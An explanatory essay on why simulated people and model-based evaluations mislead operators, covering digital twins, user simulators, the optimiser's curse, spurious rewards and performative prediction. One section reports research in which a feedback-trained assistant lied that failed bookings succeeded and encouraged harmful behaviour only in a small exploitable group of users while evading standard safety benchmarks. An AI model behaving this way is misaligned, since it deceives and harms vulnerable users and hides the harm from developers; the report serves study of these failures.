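- Twins lean towards certain opinions. They trusted other people more than their originals did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- Twins are too rational and know too much. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, for instance, and to choose the options that better reasoning would favour.

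Too little variety among simulated people can mislead an operator even when their average is right. Suppose an agency plans to move its application form online. Claimants' ability to use the form follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and anyone below 20 gives up. About 6,700 out of 100,000 claimants would then give up. If the simulated claimants have the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, only about 135 out of 100,000 give up, so the agency sees no need for a helpline.

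Stereotyping produces a systematic error within each group. Suppose half of the 100,000 claimants are older, and 30% of the older claimants and 15% of the younger ones need help. If the twins exaggerate this difference so much that they predict every older claimant will need help and no younger one will, the agency will offer help to 35,000 people who don't need it and overlook 7,500 who do.

### Why earlier results looked better

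Two earlier projects reported more encouraging figures. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a standard American social survey. Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected the 500 answers that Peng and colleagues later used and reported 72% accuracy and 88% relative accuracy.

Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers when asked again. This sensibly allows for human inconsistency, but it makes a weak result look strong if guessing scores well. The figures from Toubia and colleagues imply that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. Random answers would have a relative accuracy of 77% if they scored 62.9% on those questions, as they did in the Columbia studies.

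Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 7, 4 and 1, Ben answers 5, 4 and 3, and both of their twins answer 6, 4 and 2. Each twin's answers correlate perfectly with the person's and have an accuracy of 0.89, but the twins are identical, so they contain no information about how Ann differs from Ben. An agency could use them to find out which of three policies is most popular, but not to decide which people to offer a policy to.

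Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found medium to large correlations across questions, but correlations across people in the same data were mostly below 0.30. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise reports that low average error on personality questionnaires often came from predictions close to the population average.

The earlier projects also relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language model's training text. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this. Their twins strongly favoured a default option in a classic experiment, as people do, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same tendency.

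Later models have not removed these problems. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but none exceeded the correlation of 0.232 that GPT-4.1 achieved with its randomness turned off. Zhang and Ma checked whether twins reproduced 16 effects of biased reasoning that appear in the human data. Google's Gemma 4 reproduced 5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash 11, compared with 7 for two older DeepSeek models. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, refusal rates for the five models with reported figures, including Gemma 4, ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. A health agency relying on those twins would greatly underestimate how many people would refuse.

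*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that twins built on Gemini and GPT-5-mini gave more deliberate, reasoned answers than the people they were modelled on. Detailed personal information improved the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's ratings, so the Columbia result on accuracy may not hold for every model and task.

### Simulated customers

User simulators have a harder task than survey twins because each message they write affects what the assistant does next. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a common test in which an assistant handles airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. Both groups played the customer on the same 165 tasks, with the same assistant, built on GPT-5.2.

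They scored how closely each simulator resembled people by averaging six components. Four of them concern behaviour: style of writing, how much information the customer gives and when, requests for clarification, and reactions to trouble. Each behavioural component averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

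GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The fifth component compares the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares their ratings of the assistant afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest total. The last column compares separate groups of people with one another:

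| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns.

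Such cooperative customers make the assistant look better than it is. It succeeded with 63.6% of the people but with up to 77.8% of the simulated customers. A company that expected the higher rate would have about 14,000 more failures than planned per 100,000 requests. The assistant succeeded less often with four simulators fine-tuned to behave like users or characters than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, not to realism.

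The index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, but a simulator with a low score can still give a fair test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the human success rates, with an average gap of 8 points, but it scored only 60.3 overall because it wrote and reacted so differently from people. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. The human benchmark is also limited because the participants were Americans playing a role, and customers who really want their money back may be less patient.

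The gap persists with later models. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as customers, and the assistant's success rate rose to between 82.4% and 84.4%. They compare this with 63.6% for human customers, which is also the figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with an assistant built on GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from that older study, part of the larger gap may be due to a better assistant, since the newer test's assistant used GPT-5.5.

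Tests for sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell people what they want to hear, often depend on a simulated user challenging the assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real and simulated replies at the same point in a conversation. Whether the assistant challenged or endorsed the user's opinion affected real users' objections far more than those of the main GPT simulator, which objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

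### Training an assistant on simulated users

Developers also use simulators in reinforcement learning, where an assistant tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant this way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Other language models scored the conversations between the assistants and the simulators.

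The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained on role-play to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58% of the time, and to the one trained on role-play 57% of the time.

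A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would not have noticed the difference between the two trained assistants, which scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Using a larger language model for the role-play brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did. The human trial covered only writing, and in an automated test the choice of simulator made no significant difference to maths or programming.

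Small errors in a simulator can also build up during a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved a limit on how much. Let H be the number of turns, R the largest possible reward per turn, and δᵢ the simulator's error at turn i, meaning the total difference between its probabilities for each possible reply and a real user's. If J is the assistant's expected total reward, then

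|J(real) − J(simulated)| ≤ R × Σ (H − i)δᵢ,

where i runs from 0 to H − 1. An error at turn i changes the conversation that both sides go on to answer, so it can affect the reward in all H − i turns that remain. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is 15Rδ for five turns and 55Rδ for ten.

This is the worst case. Growth can be slower if a user repeats a misunderstood request and brings the conversation back on course. It is also slower when only the final result earns a reward, because the simulator's errors then simply add up, which gives a limit of R × Σδᵢ, or 5Rδ for five turns and 10Rδ for ten.

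In their own experiments, Wang, Yuan and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the final result. Training with a simulated user that was prompted but not fine-tuned lowered the assistant's document-editing score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with a fine-tuned simulator raised it to 34.6. One explanation is that training reinforces whatever the simulator wrongly approves, such as an edit that a real user would reject. Both simulators helped in maths. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations in which a larger language model played the user, so the experiment does not show that it behaved more like real people than the prompted one did.

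Phan and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on human conversations. Assistants trained on it averaged 29.5 with nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained on GPT-5.5. The researchers did not test these assistants with people, so the trial by Suh and colleagues is more direct evidence that a realistic simulator produces a better assistant.

### Calibrating a simulation on human answers

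An operator can survey a small sample of people and use their answers to correct the twins. If n people have answered and N others have only twins, one standard estimate of the population average is

λ × (average answer of the N twins) + average of (person's answer − λ × their twin's answer) over the n people,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the twins get. Suppose 80% of 10,000 twins would accept an online form. In a survey of 200 other people, 60% would accept it, although 80% of their twins would. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 80 + (60 − 80), or 60%.

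The correction removes the bias, but the 200 people would have given the same 60% without any twins. The twins make the estimate more precise only if they help to predict which people will say yes. If people's answers have variance σ² and correlate with their twins' answers at ρ, then with a very large N and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is

σ²(1 − ρ²)/n.

At a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls by 4%, so a survey of 500 people becomes as precise as one of about 521.

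Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested how much twins built on GPT-4.1-mini could reduce the need for human data in 12 classic experiments. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the average effect was similar for people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94). But among participants who saw the same wording, the correlation between people's responses and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins were useless for making the estimate more precise. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26, below the roughly 0.32 (ρ² > 0.1) needed to make up for a survey that is 10% short of its planned size.

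The researchers also tried a topic better suited to twins, which was how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. In the original survey the overestimates ranged from 24 to 38 points. The researchers had each model predict the answers of a second group of people and corrected the predictions with answers from the first. The table shows the average distance, in points, from the original survey's results:

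| Model | No correction | 25 people | 100 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.6 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.5 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.5 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.9 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.4 started out far more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini, but with 100 human answers the two were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the accuracy then came from the human answers. For Llama 4 Scout, a large gap remained however many answers the researchers added. Answers from the first group can correct the model's error for that group, but they leave any difference between its predictions for the two groups unchanged. Since nobody in the second group answered these questions, the researchers could not tell whether the groups really differ or the model is wrong about one of them.

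Calibration can therefore correct an average more easily than predictions about individuals. Zhang and Ma found the same with personality questionnaires. Correcting each question separately removed almost all the difference in average scores but had little effect on the correlations across people. Adjusting the twins' answers to match the spread of people's answers made those correlations worse. In the example of the online form, the agency could use calibration to estimate that about 6,700 claimants will give up, but not to identify which ones. A correction based on one form may also fail for a different form, for the reason Lucas gave about untried economic policies.

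A small human sample can show how much user simulators inflate assistants' success rates. If every assistant scores 14 points higher with simulated users, a developer can subtract 14 points from each score, and the ranking stays the same. If the inflation differs between assistants, the ranking may be wrong, so Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat some of the tasks.

Making the simulator behave more like people is harder. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a subset of 50 tasks, because it overdid some behaviours and neglected others. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Changing the prompt altered such statistics, but a classifier shown one real and one simulated session still identified the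 real one at least 85% of the time.

Fine-tuning on human conversations works better but needs far more data. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on 21.2 million examples. On τ-bench, all the purpose-built simulators they tested, including their own, gave success rates within 10.3 points of the human figure, while the ready-made models were off by at least 14.9 points. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a simulator that raised the best score on the paper's measures from 14.1% to 46.2%, although real conversations still scored more than 30 points higher.

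## How choosing the best-looking option favours the model's errors

Operators often use a behavioural model to compare options and adopt the one with the highest predicted value. A benefit agency might test twenty versions of a letter on simulated claimants and send everyone the version with the best predicted response. Even if the predictions are right on average, the prediction for the chosen letter will tend to be too high. A letter can come top because it is good or because the model overestimated it, and picking the top letter selects for both.

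### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The proof is short, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let v be an option's true value and V its estimated value, and suppose that each estimate is right on average. The operator chooses option c, which has the highest estimate, while option b is truly the best. Then

V_c − v_c ≥ V_c − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

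The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last term is the error for one fixed option, which averages zero. The expected overestimate for the chosen option is therefore at least zero, and above zero if errors sometimes put another option ahead of the best one.

The effect is largest when all the options are equally good. Suppose their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of n estimates is below x only if all n of them are, so if F(x) is the probability that one estimate is below x, the probability for the highest is F(x)ⁿ. Its average rises with n:

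| Options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overestimate of the winner | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

If all twenty letters would really get a 30% response, and each prediction has a typical error of 2 points, the letter with the highest prediction will have a predicted response of about 33.7%. With 100 letters, it would be about 35%. The agency would expect a gain of several points from choosing among letters that all work equally well.

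The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the operator picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.07. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the 0.54 figure, replacing the 0.22 in the original paper, which had a mistake in its simulation.

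Shared errors also weaken this effect. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is either 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is half a point too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. For example, a mistake about next year's economy may raise the predictions for every letter by the same amount without affecting which letter is chosen.

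The same problem arises when a decision rule selects people. The lender, for example, can fund only 1,000 of its 100,000 applicants. Suppose their true default risks follow a bell curve around 8% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the model's errors are independent of those risks and have the same standard deviation. The 1,000 applicants with the lowest predictions have an average predicted risk of 4.2% but an average true risk of 6.1%. Using the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a good loan and $9,000 lost on a bad one, the lender expects an average profit of $577 per loan but gets $388. Choosing applicants at random would have earned $200 per loan, so the model still improves profit, but by only half as much as the lender expected.

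### Judging a rule by the model that chose it

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to a person under a different decision, so they often estimate the benefit of a new decision rule by using a model to fill in the missing outcomes. This is called model-based evaluation. If they also used that model to choose the rule, they count the model's overestimates as benefits.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. ("Winner's curse" is another name for this bias.) All but two used a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 used the same model to choose the decision and evaluate it. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately.

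They then simulated a real problem, the placement of refugees in American cities. Resettlement agencies want to send people where they are likely to find work. Two research teams had trained models on past placements, used them to find better matches, and estimated gains in employment of between 22% and 75%. Bastani and colleagues created artificial refugees with similar characteristics and 43 possible locations, but made it impossible for any matching to help. Each refugee's chance of finding work was

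½ × (a number that depends on the person) + ½ × (a number that depends on the place).

Suppose Ann's number is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2, while one city's is 0.5 and the other's is 0.1. If Ann goes to the better city, her chance of getting a job is 0.55 and Ben's is 0.15. If they swap, both have a chance of 0.35. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way. With any number of people, the expected total doesn't depend on who goes where, as long as every place is full.

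The researchers trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 new artificial refugees, and repeated the test 250 times. Model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60%, but the true gain was zero. The bias was largest for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and more moderate for two other kinds of model. This order changed in other versions of the simulation.

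These results show that a large gain under model-based evaluation is weak evidence that a system helps refugees, because the method can produce such a gain even when no real improvement is possible. The two published systems may still help, since the simulation assumed that no match is better than any other, and real cities may well suit some people better than others.

### Why a second model can repeat the mistake

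An obvious remedy is to judge the rule with a different model. Whether this works depends on the kind of error. If R is the evaluating model's error for a given person and decision, then

estimated value of the rule = true value + average of R over the decisions the rule makes.

R may average zero over past decisions and still be positive for the decisions the rule selects. If R is only random noise, a model trained on separate data will have different noise, and the bias disappears. Bootstrapping is a substitute that needs no new data. Researchers draw samples from the original records, with repeats, and train a copy of the model on each sample. But the copies are trained on many of the same records, so they share some of the original model's random errors.

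Systematic errors can survive even with entirely new data. Bastani and colleagues prove this with two simple cases. In the first, the model is misspecified. Suppose a lender has set credit limits at random between zero and $10,000. Average profit rises in a straight line to $100 at a limit of $9,900, then drops to zero at $10,000. A model that assumes a straight line throughout explains 96% of the variation in profit. It recommends a limit of $10,000 for everyone and predicts a profit of $99.50 per customer, but the lender earns nothing. A second straight-line model, trained on millions of new customers, would make the same prediction.

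The researchers acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely when a rule depends on a single number. But a rule that uses dozens of facts about each person has many more places where a model can be badly wrong without losing much overall accuracy.

The second case involves regularisation, a penalty on large effects that stops a model from fitting noise. Suppose better English helps refugees equally in cities A and B, but the agency has sent almost everyone to B. Its records cannot show whether English helps everywhere or only in B, so a common form of regularisation divides the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people with poor English would do better in A, and the rule sends them there for no benefit. If one standard deviation of English skill actually raises some measure of success by 10 points, the false gain averages 2 points. Models trained on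 new samples divide the effect the same way until there are enough records from A to tell the two explanations apart.

In the refugee simulation, bootstrapped copies of a heavily regularised regression had at least as much bias as the original. Bootstrapping reduced the bias for gradient-boosted trees but left it large. It removed most of the bias for honest random forests, the third kind of model, but not in other versions of the simulation.

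### Checking the refugee results against real placements

Researchers can avoid the problem by using outcomes that really happened. Inverse probability weighting keeps only the people whom the agency sent where the algorithm would have sent them. It weights each person by one divided by the probability of that placement, so someone who had a 2% chance of being sent to a city counts as 50 people. The method doesn't use a model to fill in outcomes, but it requires that the agency's past choices were effectively random or depended only on recorded facts.

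The disadvantage is that matches are rare. If 1,000 refugees were split equally among 43 cities, only about 23 would be in their recommended city by chance. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to train a model that looks accurate but too little to precisely check the rule it recommends.

They sent their criticism to both refugee-matching teams before publishing it. One team replied with new estimates based on real placements. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, reanalysed the data, models and assignments from their original 2018 study, as well as newer models and data. The combined method in the table starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted outcomes. Gains are in percentage points of employment, with 95% confidence intervals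 in brackets:

| Method | Original analysis | Updated analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Real outcomes only | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Combined | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

About 34% of the refugees had found work under the agency's own placements, so even the smallest estimate in the table would be a worthwhile improvement. The team repeated the analysis with other weights and with small cities grouped together. Every estimate was positive, and many of the intervals excluded zero.

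This is good evidence that at least some of the original gain was real, because errors in the model cannot explain a gain in the outcomes-only estimates. But the intervals are wide, and the different versions largely reuse the same placements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be. The true gain could be much smaller than the model's figure. The calculations also assume that one refugee's placement does not affect another's chance of a job. That assumption may be wrong if the algorithm sends many similar people to the same city.

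Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have protected them, because it pulled their models' predictions towards the average. But regularisation can cause an evaluation to understate the gain by flattening real differences between cities. It can also produce a false gain by creating differences that do not exist, as in the example of English skill.

### When the objective contains a spurious part

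The same selection problem arises when the model's error is in its picture of what people want. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses an assistant trained on a reward that is partly wrong:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that a reply is really acceptable, s is a spurious feature that raters happen to reward, such as a confident tone, and α is the weight on the true part. Training makes high-reward replies more likely but penalises the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour. The result is

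new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(r/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

In a numerical example from Gans, α is 0.6 and the assistant has three possible replies:

| Reply | Original probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
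| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward looks like a good guide. Across the replies that the assistant originally gives, its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. But the reply with the highest reward is the least acceptable of the three. Gans compares the original assistant with one under extremely strong optimisation, and applying the formula at settings in between shows how the change happens:

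| Penalty λ | Share of reply 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces reply 2 with reply 1, and users benefit. Once reply 2 has almost disappeared, further optimisation replaces reply 1 with reply 3, and acceptability falls below its starting point. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see no reason to stop.

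This also happens if we leave the assistant untrained and use the same reward to pick the best of several replies. Reply 3 wins whenever it appears at least once, which happens 18% of the time with 10 draws from the original assistant and 87% of the time with 100.

In the lending example, selecting by a noisy score gave worse results than the scores predicted, but always beat choosing at random. The result is worse here because reward no longer reliably predicts acceptability among the highest-scoring replies. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the raters share a bias towards confident replies, and averaging over more ratings does not remove a shared bias.

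### Assistants that learned to exploit 2% of users

A reward can also be right for most people and wrong for a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an assistant learns from such a reward. They put Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, in conversations with users simulated by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the assistant on them, and started again with the updated assistant.

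At first, harmful replies could win over all the simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users who could not see the failure disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as gambling, smoking or theft and rated encouragement highly, so the assistant learned to encourage them.

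The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having only some users reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. In background notes, they described these users as gullible or dependent on the assistant, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice.

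Invented ratings show why training favours treating exploitable users differently. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 3, while the exploitable 2% rate good advice 4 and encouragement 9. Giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 7.92, and encouraging everyone earns 3.12. Encouraging only the exploitable users and giving everyone else good advice earns 8.02, the highest possible average. The developer sees satisfaction rise by a tenth of a point, while in a service with a million users, 20,000 people get harmful advice.

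The assistant learned to identify exploitable users without being told who they were. In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, it used favourite colour to pick them out when that was the only difference between the two groups' notes. When the groups began with identical messages and no notes, it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

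Adding standard safety examples to each round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model before training often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

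The assistant trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these standard tests did little to detect the problem. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores without removing the harmful behaviour, which could give developers false confidence.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in practice. The researchers built the exploitable users' weakness into the simulation, and simulated users can differ greatly from real ones. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the largest model, tested in a less extensive follow-up, had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues respond that their main result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but ratings from real users may be too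 sparse or inconsistent for an assistant to learn to distinguish those users from the rest.

Two cases involving real people provide some evidence for the general mechanism, but neither shows an assistant singling out a vulnerable minority. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which assistants trained on human feedback became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update's training had drawn partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

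### Independent data and shrinkage

The simplest protection against the optimiser's curse is to retest the winning option on people whose data were not used to choose it. If the agency sends its winning letter to a new random sample of claimants, the response rate in that sample is an unbiased estimate of the letter's true rate, however many letters the agency compared before.

When new data are too expensive, one alternative is to use the corrected estimates and confidence intervals that Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) developed in *Inference on Winners* for an option that won a comparison. Bastani and colleagues warn that such corrections generally require each original estimate to be unbiased. That assumption is reasonable when a randomised trial compares a few letters, each sent to everyone in its group, but much less so when a model chooses each person's letter, because the model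 may be misspecified or regularised. Bastani and colleagues recommend research on ways to find rules that are easier to check, such as merging similar options or choosing the rule with the best chance of a provable improvement.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average before comparing them. If true values vary around an average m with variance τ², and estimates have error variance σ², the corrected value is

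m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

In the lending example, both variances are 1, so the correction moves each applicant's prediction halfway to the average of 8%. For the 1,000 selected applicants, this raises the average prediction from 4.2% to 6.1%, the true figure.

Shrinkage can also change which option looks best if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose letters get an average response rate of 30%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between letters. Letter A got 38% in a small test with a typical error of 4 points, and letter B got 35% in a larger test with a typical error of 1 point. Shrinkage reduces the estimate for A to 31.6% and the estimate for B to 34%, so the agency should choose B.

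Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the average and the spread of the true values. With many similar options, hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate both from the options themselves. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), two groups of researchers independently proposed it around 2006. This remedy is harder to apply to a single new policy unlike any the operator has tried.

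### Brainard's rule and the limits of caution

Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less of whatever the model recommends. The economist William Brainard worked out how much less in 1967, for a government unsure how strongly its policies affect the economy. Suppose an operator wants to change an outcome by y and chooses an amount of action x. Each unit of action changes the outcome by an uncertain amount with mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared distance from the target is

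(μx − y)² + σ²x².

The first term is the average miss, and the second grows with the size of the action because a larger action multiplies the uncertainty. Setting the derivative to zero gives Brainard's rule:

x = μy/(μ² + σ²).

An operator who ignored the uncertainty would choose y/μ. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the best action is 80% of that amount. An agency that wants to raise its response rate by 10 points should therefore choose the action predicted to raise it by 8, which reduces the expected squared miss from 25 to 20.

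Gans similarly recommends a larger λ for training assistants when the developer cannot be sure that the reward is right, because it limits how far the assistant can move towards replies with a high spurious score. In the example with three replies, λ = 0.03 is much safer than λ = 0.005. But finding a good value requires some measure of whether replies are really acceptable, and a value that works well on average may still allow harm to a small group.

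Brainard's rule depends on several assumptions that often fail:

- **The average effect is right.** If the agency picked its policy because the estimated effect was high, the curse may have inflated μ. Suppose the true average is 0.5, with σ still 0.5. The rule then recommends 10 units of action, so cutting back to 8 moves the agency further from the best choice.
- **Missing the target is equally bad in both directions.** In an epidemic or a bank run, doing too little can be far worse than doing too much.
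- **Half an action has half the effect.** A bank guarantee that covers too few depositors may not stop a run at all.
- **The effect is unrelated to other shocks.** If reminders work best in exactly those months when few people would otherwise respond, they also reduce the ups and downs in the response rate. The best action can then be larger than the naive one.

Caution also does little good if the model has the direction of the effect wrong, because a weaker version of a harmful policy still does damage, though less of it.

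The most serious difficulty is that operators usually calculate σ from the noise in their data. In the credit limit example, with unlimited data, the lender's straight-line model would give the same answer every time. Its measured uncertainty would be zero, so neither shrinkage nor Brainard's rule would change the recommended $10,000 limit. The lender would discover the mistake only by trying that limit on some customers and measuring the profit.

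## How people's responses change what the model predicts

Customers who get a $10,000 credit limit may spend and repay differently from the people in a lender's old records, because the limit itself affects them. Merton described such responses in bank runs, and Lucas described them in economic policy. Since 2020, computer scientists have studied what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced.

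Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their review *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a party would win 60% of the vote if pollsters forecast 0%, but loses 0.2 points for every point in its forecast because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 50% then produces a result of 50%. A forecast that matches its own result always exists if a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

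### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea from single forecasts to trained models. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data the population produces once the operator deploys the model θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one person's data z. The performative risk is then

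PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model the operator chooses. Here θ appears twice, because the choice of model affects both the predictions and the people. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by predicting people better as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing people so that they are easier to predict, which they call steering.

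The optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that performs best on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting the best model to them and starting again.

### How a constant error grows

Suppose a feed predicts how many minutes of cooking videos its average user will watch each day, and shows more of them when the prediction is higher. The average user watches 2 minutes regardless of the prediction, plus 0.8 minutes for every minute predicted. If the feed predicts 10 minutes, the average user watches 2 + 8 = 10, so the prediction is stable and correct.

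Now a logging error adds 1 minute to everyone's record, for example by counting videos that play while the phone lies on a table. The feed retrains on the records:

| Retraining round | Prediction | Minutes watched | Minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 11 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Final state | 15 | 14 | 15 |

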